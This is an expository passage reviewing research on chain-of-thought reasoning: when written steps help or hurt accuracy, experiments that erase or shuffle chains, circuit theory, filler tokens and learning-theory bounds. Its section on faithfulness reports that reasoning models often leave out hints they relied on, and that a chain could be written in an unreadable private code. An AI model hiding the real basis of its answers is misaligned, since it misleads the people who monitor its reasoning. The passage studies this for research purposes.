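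The human times are the weakest part. They refer to people working with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks already had measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of measured times. Ward and colleagues report that the trend is roughly the same when only questions with measured times are included.

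Human time is also a poor measure of serial depth. A person may need three minutes to search a long list, which attention can do in one layer, or to remember a fact that the model has stored. As a second measure, the group let OpenAI's o3-mini attempt each question eight times with a chain of thought and used the length of its shortest successful chain. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens on this measure, meaning that without written steps it answered about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed that many tokens.

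This would be impossible if each of those tokens were a serial step that depended on the one before. Some of the questions partly test factual recall, and a stronger model can do more in each pass. But much of what o3-mini wrote was probably not needed for serial computation. Tomlinson and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since GPT-5.2 needed only 200 words for problems on which it normally wrote far more.

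### Questions on which steps lower accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they think aloud. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six such tasks and predicted which ones models would also do worse on when using chain of thought. They expected worse performance on three tasks where the difficulty lies in putting something into words or in looking for a simple rule.

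In one task, models saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar and had to decide whether a new string followed it too. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% when it answered directly to 64.4% when it wrote steps first. Of the eight models tested with and without steps, seven did worse with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. On a smaller set of problems, o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%, but these are different models, so the gap may not be due to the steps alone.

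In the grammar task, the model isn't given the finite-state machine that generated the strings, so it can't check a new string against the machine step by step, as it could when following the cups. The wrong strings differ from correct ones by a single letter, so noticing an unfamiliar combination of letters may often be enough. Attention can compare the new string with all 15 examples at once, whereas a chain of thought is likely to commit the model to a rule based on only a few of them.

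The second task was to find the same person's face among five similar ones. All six models tested were less accurate when they wrote out steps, though one model's drop could have been due to chance. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Describing hair and eye colour doesn't help tell the faces apart when the same description fits all of them.

In the third task, the model labelled ten vehicles repeatedly and was told the right answer each time. One feature predicted the label for 80% of the vehicles, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so remembering the colours was enough for a perfect score. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average to label all ten correctly when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it wrote steps. With steps, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by using only the 80% feature.

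For the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues expected no such loss, because people find these tasks hard for reasons that don't apply to models, such as a small working memory. The results were mostly neutral or positive, with a few losses. When models had to spot contradictions between two statements, GPT-4o improved by more than 40 points on two of the three sets of statements, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about five. The predictions were accurate enough to be more useful than a list of failures collected afterwards, but six tasks picked from psychology can't show how common such failures are.

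Written steps don't always help newer models either. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt contained one example. Thinking made practically no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks that it already did almost perfectly. In *BrainBench* (2026), thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means, but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. *BrainBench* attributes this harm to long chains, which give the model chances to abandon a first answer that is sometimes right.

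*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning on judging the mood of a text. Reasoning lowered the average score from 91.5 to 86.7 on film reviews, where the task is simple, and raised it from 36.6 to 38.6 on a much finer classification of emotions. The film-review scores varied so much between models that their averages are only a rough guide.

A longer chain can itself lower accuracy. According to the survey of reasoning models mentioned above, accuracy often rises with the length of the chain and then falls. Work cited in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the fall to errors that accumulate from step to step. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what other people believe or intend, limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. This suggests that the extra length was partly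 responsible, and that wrong answers didn't have long chains only because the questions were hard.

### How well the serial account fits

The gains are concentrated in mathematics and symbolic tasks, as the serial account predicts. This is also evidence against the idea that written steps work mainly as a cue that brings out knowledge from pretraining. If they did, questions about facts should benefit the most, but MMLU questions without an equals sign barely benefit. However, scores on such exams are often already high. On ARC-Challenge, Kurtulush's models answered 82% to 95% correctly without a chain of thought, which leaves little room for a gain.

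The theory of expressive power doesn't explain why models sometimes do worse with written steps. Extra decoding steps can't reduce what a Transformer is able to compute, because suitable weights could ignore the chain and give the direct answer at the end. So the losses must come from what models learned to do with their own text, which the theory doesn't cover. It also couldn't predict that the small models of 2022 would do worse with steps.

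It also leaves out much of what reasoning models do with a long chain. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary instruction-trained ones on six benchmarks, and the thinking models won on four. Some of those wins came from making fewer errors. On tasks where step-by-step computation helps, thinking models also recovered from a detected error two to three times as often as the ordinary models. On LogiQA2, which the paper describes as a pattern-matching task, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher. A model needs extra serial steps to go back and fix a mistake, but having room for those steps doesn't teach it to notice the mistake.

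Serial depth also doesn't determine which steps to write. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave models the facts of Chinese insider-trading cases. Asking a model to design its own analysis consistently improved its reasoning, while giving it steps set by legal experts had mixed results. This shows that a sequence of steps that suits lawyers may not suit a model. It doesn't show that writing steps leads to more correct verdicts, because the scores measure how coherent the reasoning was and how well it matched that of experts, and even the basic prompt asked for a full chain of reasoning.

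## Experiments that erase, shuffle or replace the steps

In these experiments, researchers let the model write its chain of thought as usual, edit the chain, put the edited version back into the context and make the model answer immediately. The weights and the question stay the same, so apart from random sampling, a different answer must come from the edit. Comparing a model that writes steps with one that answers directly is less controlled, because the two usually get different prompts and sometimes have different weights.

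In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight multiple-choice exams. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded the steps and replaced them with dots. The chain changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

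How much the answers depended on the chain had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. A model can follow its own steps closely and still reach a wrong answer. On LogiQA, a logic exam, the answers depended on the chain more than on any other exam except AQuA, yet writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one point.

A drop in accuracy after an edit is also ambiguous because the strangeness of the edited text may itself cause the drop. The model has probably never been given a page of dots in place of its reasoning. To interpret the drop, it helps to know how well the best possible model could do without the chain.

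### The ceiling of a task

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, work this out with circuits. One forward pass fits into a TC0 circuit, and they call any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size shallow. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it:

shallowₙ(d, s) = sup Pr[C(x) = y(x)], over all circuits C of depth at most d with at most nˢ gates.

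Here x is a random question of length n and y(x) is its correct answer. The circuits may use random bits. The limits d and s must be fixed before n, because at any single length a big enough circuit can be a lookup table of all the answers.

Unlike the worst-case proofs about direct answering, the ceiling is an average over questions. He and colleagues call a task average-case serial if its ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed margin as questions get longer, and maximally serial if shallow circuits do no better than guessing. For long random lists whose entries have to be combined in order, the ceilings are:

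| Entries in the list | Guessing | Ceiling | What a shallow circuit can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, added modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | Count |
| Elements of A₄ × Z₅, a group built from even reorderings of four objects and addition modulo 5 | 1/60 | 1 | Find the whole product, with a cleverer circuit |
| Any reorderings of five objects (S₅) | 1/120 | 1/60 | Tell whether the result is odd or even, then guess |
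| Even reorderings of five objects (A₅) | 1/60 | 1/60 | Guess |

The ceiling also depends on the distribution of questions. If nearly every list of even reorderings contains at most three entries that move anything, a shallow circuit can find those entries and combine them, so the ceiling is close to 1. Every shallow circuit still fails on some lists, but those lists are rare.

The last row of the table is proved by contradiction. Suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists of even reorderings. Take any list g₁, …, gₙ, draw random even reorderings h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ by hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. When the new list is multiplied out, each hᵢ between the ends cancels with the hᵢ⁻¹ after it, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁⋯gₙ)hₙ. The new list is completely random, so the circuit still does slightly better than guessing on it, and undoing h₀⁻¹ and hₙ turns its output into a guess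 at g₁⋯gₙ. A larger shallow circuit can do this for many randomized lists in parallel and compare the pattern of guesses with the known pattern of errors. It would then solve every list, which is impossible if TC0 and NC1 differ (strictly, He and colleagues assume that shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length).

### Necessity, depth and locality

He and colleagues prove three theorems about what a Transformer can do at test time.

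Erasing the chain tests its *necessity*. The chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots, random tokens or the question repeated. The model loses the work done in the original chain and has to answer in one pass over the question and the replacement. That pass is a shallow circuit, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for such circuits. On long lists of even reorderings, a model that is perfect with its original chain must drop to about 1/60 accuracy.

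*Depth* asks whether something cheaper could have written the chain. Let a shallow circuit write chains for the same questions, and let η be the average total variation distance between its chains and the model's. This distance is 0 if the two write the same chains with the same probabilities, and 1 if they never write the same one. The theorem is

accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

Replacing the model's own chains with the circuit's changes its accuracy by at most η. This replacement is also a form of erasing, so the resulting accuracy is at most the ceiling, and η must be at least the gap between the model's original accuracy and the ceiling. For a model that gets 95% on a task with a ceiling of 60%, η is at least 0.35. Consequently, no training method can compress the chain for a serial task into a fixed number of tokens or latent steps without losing accuracy on long questions.

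*Locality* follows because the model produces the final answer in a single pass after the chain ends. A shallow circuit could therefore compute the answer from the question and the chain, so all the serial work has happened in the chain. After any edit to the chain, the model can be no more accurate than the best shallow circuit given the question and the edited chain.

The theorems hold for any weights, whether imitation, reinforcement learning or something else produced them. They have two limits that matter for experiments. They constrain a model only on questions long enough for its depth, and they give only an upper bound on accuracy, so a model without its chain may do much worse than the bound.

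### Erasing chains on lists with a known ceiling

He and colleagues trained small Transformers on all four kinds of list. Models that wrote the running product after each entry had perfect accuracy on lists of up to 128 entries. With the chain erased, their accuracy on even reorderings fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The accuracy of models also trained with reinforcement learning on final answers fell from 71–80% to below 2%.

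This agrees with the theorem, but accuracy fell just as far on addition modulo 60, where the ceiling is 1. These models had learned to answer only by reading a chain, so they failed without one whether or not the task was serial. The drop alone therefore can't show that a task needs serial steps.

Models trained without a chain are a better test. He and colleagues gave them the running product as a label at every position, as in Li and colleagues' hint condition. On even reorderings, two-layer models tracked about 8 entries, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. On addition modulo 60, four-layer models tracked all 128 entries. On A₄ × Z₅, accuracy was only a quarter, although the ceiling was 1, because the models learned the part of the product that depends on counting and guessed the rest. Limited depth seems to explain the failure on even reorderings, while the failure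 on A₄ × Z₅ seems to come from training.

Four-layer models did no better than guessing when the chain gave only every second running product, or fewer, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. From this result, He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. But a chain with half as many steps also grows with the input, and each step would only have to combine two entries, which four layers can easily do. The cause is more likely training, since Amiri and colleagues' small models coped with such gaps on parity.

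The same caution applies to large models. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a story version of the problem, in which an object is rotated several times and the model must name its final orientation out of 60. With at most 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. With dots in place of the chain, no model exceeded 3%. Accuracy was about as low on the groups with a ceiling of 1, where the researchers had expected almost no drop. A large model should also have enough layers to combine four rotations, so the theorem doesn't explain the failure there.

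Replacing the chain with filler has its clearest effect when the task is to count marked items in a text. On the 16-item version, it cut the largest model's accuracy from 97% to 17%, even though a single pass can count by averaging.

### Erasing and shuffling on mathematics problems

The ceiling for ordinary mathematics is unknown. He et al. tested three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also tested Qwen3-32B on two years of AIME, a harder American competition. After editing the chain, they closed the model's thinking block so that it had to give a final answer without further reasoning.

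Replacing the chain with dots cost the four models 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500. It cost Qwen3-32B 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one. On MATH-500 the models still got 13% to 33% right, and the largest did best. The pattern was much the same in 19 other Qwen3 checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning, some of them with random rewards. (The researchers left out three more whose answers ignored the chain entirely.)

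So these models rely heavily on what they have written. Given the counting result, we can't infer from the size of the drop how much of it comes from a need for serial steps.

Keeping only the beginning of the chain shows when the answer becomes available. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME:

| Part of the chain kept | Correct answers | Problems whose kept part already states the answer |
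|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model rarely reached an answer before its written steps did, but this varies by model and problem. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), nearly half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct when only the first quarter of the chain was kept. Cutting the chain also corrected some wrong answers.

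Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on every model and benchmark. It would be a mistake to conclude that the order of reasoning doesn't matter. The model wrote the sentences in order, each one building on earlier ones, and the shuffle came afterwards. All that remained was to find the sentence that states the answer, which is easy for attention. (*CRoS* (2026) turns this test into a training reward, which is higher if shuffling the lines makes the original answer less likely.)

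Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing did. Accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 33% on MATH-500, although the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. explain that putting tokens back in order requires serial computation, which the model can't do in one pass.

That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, as one of their own propositions shows. They construct two models that write identical chains. The first answers with the most common token in its chain, so it stays perfectly accurate after a shuffle. The second checks whether the chain is in the proper order and guesses if it isn't. The shuffled chain contains the same information in both cases, so the second model's drop in accuracy reflects only how it reads the chain. High accuracy after a shuffle is more informative, since it proves that the answer was still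 readable.

Shuffling also lowers other models' accuracy far less. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled all the words across entire chains for the 2025 AIME. OLMo-3.1-32B still got 77.7%, about what it got with the chain intact, and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 89.7%. Part of the difference may be that AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, and shuffling words keeps a number like 204 together, while shuffling tokens can separate its digits.

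A less drastic test is to edit a single step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupts one step, deletes everything after it and has the model continue from there. The model may ignore the error, correct it or carry it through to the answer. If the rest of the chain is kept, corrupting one step often doesn't change the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes this to redundancy, because the model can recover the answer from other steps. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored its chain.

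### What dots can compute

Replacing the steps with filler tokens, such as dots, tests whether a model benefits from the content of the steps or only from the extra computation that comes with any additional text. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues (2022) found that rows of dots didn't help. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no gain from strings of dots as long as the longest chains, and accuracy fell slightly on two of their exams.

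Theory predicts that filler tokens such as dots have a limited benefit, because they give the model more positions to compute in but no additional sequential steps. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that Transformers of fixed depth with polynomially many fillers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. For a text of n tokens, their construction uses nᵏ fillers, one for each way of choosing k positions. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the class shrinks to AC0 when numerical precision is constant, and the type of attention and the width of the vectors make no difference.

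*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses 3SUM, a problem where width should help. The model gets a list of short digit strings and has to say whether any three of them add up to all zeros, with each digit position added separately modulo 10. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes. Six dots can add the six pairs at the same time, and one of them adds 73 and 27 to get 90. In the next layer, the dots can check in parallel whether a third string cancels each sum, as 10 cancels 90.

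With 12 strings of three digits, a four-layer model got every answer right when it had dots in place of written steps, but only 66% without them, close to guessing. The models without dots had trained for five times as many passes over the data. On a simpler task with pairs, dots raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, almost as high as the 95.1% with written steps.

Models trained on dots alone reached only about 71% accuracy on lists of 14. The successful models were also trained on written chains that listed the sums of pairs, which can be computed in parallel. When the steps in the written chains depended on earlier results, the training didn't transfer to the dots in eight of nine runs. Steps in ordinary worked solutions usually do depend on earlier results, which may be why previous language models had not learned to use fillers.

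In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted a pause token at random places in the pretraining text of a billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned and tested the model with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. It beat a model trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the model finds answers in a passage, but accuracy on the word problems of GSM8K rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Written steps show the opposite pattern, with their largest gains in mathematics, as expected if pauses add width to the computation and steps add depth. However, a model this weak at mathematics is a poor test of whether pauses help there. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

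Some recent models benefit from fillers without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested models on short systems of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Fillers raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Fillers placed before the question didn't help on any of the paper's tasks, as expected, since those positions can't attend to later tokens.

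These equations have to be solved in order, but they take only a few steps, and a deep model has enough layers for them. Brauer and colleagues looked at which numbers they could decode from each layer. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to upper layers as when the model answered directly, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots seem to have helped the model make better use of a single pass.

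Extra computation doesn't fully explain the gains from filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points, depending on the task, the model and the type of filler. For one model multiplying four-digit numbers, the gain persisted even when the fillers couldn't attend to the question, so the model can't have been using them to work on the problem.

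### Useful steps, valid steps and honest ones

The theorems don't require that people be able to read the chain. A model tracking the five cups could write every arrangement in a private code that looks wrong to us but carries the same information. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested did about equally well when another model had paraphrased its steps, so that model, at least, didn't depend on their exact wording.

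A correct answer can also come with false steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a small model on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. One problem asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh, with all arithmetic modulo 23. Each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, so it has 39 organs, or 16 modulo 23. The marsh also has 21 manatees. A chain that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea also gets 16, but the checker marks it invalid.

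The model had seen only valid chains in training. On problems of familiar length, its answers and its steps were nearly always both right. On the longest test problems it got 58% of the answers right, and 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid chain. More than half of the invalid chains had no errors in format or arithmetic and went wrong only by using the wrong quantities. Some of the correct answers may be luck, since always answering 0 scores about 15%. (Training on corrupted steps can break the link further, to the point where a model answers well and never writes a valid chain.)

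A chain of thought can be correct and useful without being faithful. Lanham and colleagues, using a definition from earlier work, call reasoning faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Suppose a user says the answer is probably C, and the model then writes a sound argument for C without mentioning the user's suggestion. Every step may be true, and the model may need the steps to work out the details, but they leave out part of the reason for the answer. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and others in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint often mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

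Erasing or truncating the chain measures whether the answer depends on it, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues report that larger models are less faithful on most of the tasks they studied, but their measure gives a model a lower score if it can answer without the steps. On an easy sum, a capable model may compute the answer before it writes anything and still describe correctly how it did so.

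A model that does better than guessing on a long list of even reorderings can't have had the answer before it wrote the chain, so it must have used the chain to compute the answer. But the chain doesn't necessarily explain the model's choices. For example, a line of the cup table records where the cups are, but not why the model tracked them that way.

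## Learning theory on what showing the steps is worth

The models in those experiments had already learned to write useful steps. Worked steps take more work to produce than bare answers, so it matters how much they help a learner. Learning theorists measure this by the number of training examples a learner needs and by the computing time it takes to find a good rule that fits them. The two measures can give very different results.

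### One rule, applied T times

Most of this work uses a framework that Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. In this framework, an unknown rule f reads a string of tokens and outputs the next one. Starting from a question, the rule runs T times, each time reading the question and all the tokens produced so far, and the last token is the answer. The rule stays the same at every step, as a Transformer's weights do.

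The learner is given a class F of candidate rules that contains f, along with questions drawn at random. For each question, it sees all T tokens if the steps are demonstrated, or only the last token if supervision is answer-only. In both cases, it is tested on predicting the last token for new questions.

Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of questions and whichever rule in F is the true one. It depends on how flexible the class is, which is usually measured by the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the size of the largest set of questions for which the class has a rule for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class of rules "yes if the number is at least θ", with one rule for each θ, has VC dimension 1, because a single number can get either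 answer, depending on θ, but no rule gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. In ordinary learning, a class of VC dimension d needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor.

### How the number of examples grows with the chain

Joshi and colleagues proved that when a learner sees only answers, the number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to T times the VC dimension of F, and that for some classes it does grow that fast. When the learner also sees the chains, their bound grows only with log T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) then proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the number of chains needed does not depend on T if F has finite VC dimension and the vocabulary is finite.

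One of their constructions shows the difference. Each rule has its own secret, infinite string of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of that string, the rule outputs the string's next bit. Otherwise it outputs 0. The class of these rules has VC dimension 1. Let T be 1,000, and let the secret string start with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 coin flips. Each question is a row of 1 to 1,000 zeros, with every length equally likely.

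The answer to a row of t zeros is then the t-th coin flip, which gives no information about any other length. After about 1,600 examples, a learner trained only on answers has seen some 80% of the lengths and must guess the rest, so its error is about 10%. The chain for a row of t zeros contains the first t coin flips, so it also gives the answers for all shorter rows. Four chains are enough for an average error of 10%. If T were a million, four chains would still be enough, but the answer-only learner would need 1.6 million examples.

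The number of examples needed for answer-only learning can also grow more slowly than this. If only certain positions in the secret string are free to vary, it can grow like √T, or at nearly any other rate between constant and linear. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no single measure of a class similar to VC dimension can both identify the classes with slower-than-linear growth and bound their growth.

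The proof for chains treats a chain of T tokens as T ordinary examples of the rule f and then uses compression. If a learner can rebuild its final rule from a few of its training chains, the remaining chains serve as a test that the rule has passed, so the rule probably does well on new questions too. The number of chains the learner has to keep depends on F but not on T. In general that number may be exponential in the VC dimension, though for simple linear rules it is close to the smallest possible.

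For a real network, the disadvantage of training on answers alone can't keep growing with the chain length T. Joshi and colleagues show that for a finite class F, a number of examples proportional to log|F| is enough to learn from answers alone, however long the chain is. A network with N weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16N) settings, so the number of examples needed levels off at some multiple of N. That is still a very large number when N is in the billions, and the result doesn't provide a way to find the right setting.

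### What one worked example is worth

Steps can also help a learner rule out wrong rules that nearly always give the right answer. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on 1% of questions. A learner that sees only answers needs about 100 examples, on average, to find one that the rule gets wrong. If the rule's steps are wrong on half the questions, a learner that also sees the steps will usually reject it after one or two examples.

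Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) make this precise in *CoT Information*. For the true rule h* and another rule h, they define

I(h*, h) = −log Pr[h and h* give the same steps and the same answer],

where the probability is over random questions. The CoT information at error level ε, written I(ε), is the smallest such value among all the rules in the class that give a wrong answer to more than a fraction ε of questions. For a finite class H, the number of worked examples that suffices is

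m = (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε).

The proof is short. A rule with error above ε fits m random worked examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−m·I(ε)). With the m above, this is at most δ. The standard bound for answers alone has ε in place of I(ε), so one worked example is worth roughly I(ε)/ε answer-only examples. In the case above, I(ε) is log 2, or about 0.69, and the ratio is about 69.

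The group computed the ratio for small finite-state machines that read strings of ten symbols. The answer was whether the machine accepts the string, and the steps were the states it passed through. The theory predicted a gain of about 600-fold for perfect accuracy, and in simulations the learner with steps needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples. The predicted gain was larger for longer strings, because each one takes the machine through more of its transitions. Most of the gain remained when the learner was given only the early part of each chain.

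Other tasks gain much less. For a rule that computes each bit from a weighted sum of the previous eight, the predicted gain was about sixfold and the measured gain about fivefold. In both simulations, the learner listed every rule in a small class and picked one at random from those that fit the data. This tests the formula fairly but doesn't show what gradient descent would do with the same examples.

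In this theory, steps can't hurt if some rule in the class produces both the right steps and the right answers. They can hurt when the demonstrated steps don't suit the learner. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that contains a rule with perfect answers but none that can reproduce the steps. A learner that tries to minimise its errors on whole examples, steps included, then has no basis for choosing one rule over another and would do better ignoring the steps. This case deserves more attention than it gets, because the steps in real training data often come from people or other models.

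### Eight hidden bits out of thirty

The discussion so far has left out computing time. The standard example of why it matters is parity on a hidden set. Each question is a string of 30 random bits, and the answer is whether 8 particular positions, unknown to the learner, contain an odd or even number of ones.

There are 5,852,925 ways to choose 8 positions out of 30. Any wrong set gives the right answer on exactly half of all questions, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is about half a percent. The learner needs few examples, but if it tests the sets one by one, it has nearly six million to test.

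Now suppose each example also shows a chain of seven steps. The first four steps give the parities of the hidden bits two at a time, the next two combine those results in pairs, and the seventh is the answer. The first step has only 435 candidate pairs of positions to test. Each later step also combines two values already in the sequence, and all seven steps together have 3,710 candidate pairs. Twenty examples are enough to identify the correct pair for every step.

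| | Answers only | Steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates to test, 8 hidden bits of 30 | 5,852,925 | 3,710 |
| Examples needed, 8 of 30 | about 30 | about 20 |
| Candidates to test, 50 hidden bits of 100 | about 10²⁹ | about 380,000 |

Showing the steps reduces the number of examples needed by a third and the search by more than 99.9%. CoT information, I(ε), doesn't reflect any of this advantage. Replacing one hidden position with a wrong one can change the steps and the answer on exactly the same half of the questions, so I(ε) is log 2 with or without steps.

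Gradient descent improves a rule gradually instead of testing sets one by one, but with parity there is no gradual improvement to make. A set with seven of its eight positions right agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all questions, the same as a set with none right. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues named this kind of obstacle the globality barrier in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). A learner that considers only a few positions at a time finds no relation between them and the answer. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) cite this paper, among others, as showing that a chain of thought can make such tasks manageable.

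In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove a limit on training with answers alone when the hidden set is a fixed share of all the bits. A method that learns only from gradients averaged over the examples can't find the set within a certain polynomial number of updates. The proof adds a tiny worst-case error to each gradient, which is enough to mask the signal. They also prove that a one-layer Transformer trained on demonstrated steps learns the problem in a single update.

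That single update is enough because the model starts with most of the solution. Its feed-forward network already turns two bits into their parity, and its attention depends only on positions, so it only has to learn which two positions to read at each step. Kim and Suzuki also studied a harder version in which the model must build on its own earlier steps during training. The number of updates it needs then grows logarithmically, and it needs extra data to check whether its steps are sound.

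Gaussian elimination can learn parity efficiently. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so elimination can solve for the hidden set from about as many examples as there are bits, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of bits. Elimination combines individual examples, which a method that sees only averaged gradients can't do. But if some of the answers are wrong at random, elimination fails too, and theorists believe no efficient method exists for this noisy version.

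### Learning any efficient computation from small steps

The result for parity extends to every problem in P. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a simple recurrent network can learn any such problem with polynomially many examples and gradient updates, if it trains on questions followed by intermediate results. This shows that training finds suitable weights, whereas the earlier theorem about Transformers and P shows only that they exist.

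Without the steps, for some of these same problems, no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. But the steps have to be small, because in the proof by Wies and colleagues, the amount of training needed grows exponentially with the number of earlier results that a single step depends on.

The predictor itself can be very simple. Malach (2023) showed in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that linear next-token predictors trained on chains can approximate any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently. He proposed measuring a function's difficulty by its "length complexity", the number of intermediate tokens it requires. But *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that his construction, unlike a language model, uses a different predictor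 for every step. Each predictor must be learned, so the number of examples must grow with the length of the chain.

Joshi and colleagues studied chains in which the same predictor generates every token. It multiplies each of the last d bits by a weight, adds up the results, and writes 1 if the total is high enough. When the chain is visible, each token gives the learner one linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming solves thousands of those quickly. When only the final answer is visible, the learner can't write down these inequalities because the intermediate tokens are missing. No polynomial-time learner can then succeed if small circuits of majority-like gates are as hard to learn as cryptographers think, which follows, for instance, from the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption.

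The number of examples needed differs far less. With final answers alone, on the order of d² examples are enough for this class, however long the chain. With the full chains, Hanneke and colleagues brought the number down to the order of d.

Joshi and colleagues also built a class for learning programs. They represent each program as a Turing machine and measure its length by the number of the machine's internal states. The number of examples needed to learn a program depends mainly on its length and hardly at all on how long it runs. When the examples include chains of thought, the computing time for learning is polynomial in the program's running time. Chains help most when a short program runs for a very long time, because the chain shows the same few instructions over and over.

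### Trying every possible chain

In this framework each question has exactly one chain, whereas language models usually sample their tokens. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) allow for sampling in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*. Their rule gives a probability for each next bit, and the learner must estimate the probability that the last bit, the M-th, is a 1. A chain gives the learner less information in this setting, because each token is a single draw and doesn't reveal the probability behind it. Hanneke and colleagues' result that the number of chains needed doesn't depend on their length no longer holds in general. For some specially constructed classes, the number needed grows in proportion to the length.

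The paper also shows how to turn any learner that needs steps into one that needs only answers. If the original learner needs n chains of M bits each, the new one takes n questions, writes down every possible set of n chains for them, and runs the original learner on each set. One of these 2^(nM) runs uses the chains that the true rule would have produced, so at least one of the resulting predictors is probably good. The new learner then uses fresh questions with known answers to combine the predictors into one nearly as good as the best of them.

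Choosing well among K predictors takes a number of examples proportional to log K, which here is about nM. Switching to answers therefore multiplies the number of examples by no more than about M/ε, if the two learners' accuracy may differ by a constant factor. Computing time can grow far more, since ten chains of 20 bits each already allow 2²⁰⁰ possible runs, or about 10⁶⁰.

If noisy parity is as hard as theorists believe, no method can avoid this search in general. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove this for a class in which the probability of each bit depends on a weighted sum of the last d bits. This class can be learned in polynomial time from chains but, under the same assumption, not from answers alone. The difference in the number of examples needed is again smaller. For chains of length d², learning takes about d² examples from answers alone and about d from chains, ignoring logarithmic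 factors and the dependence on accuracy.

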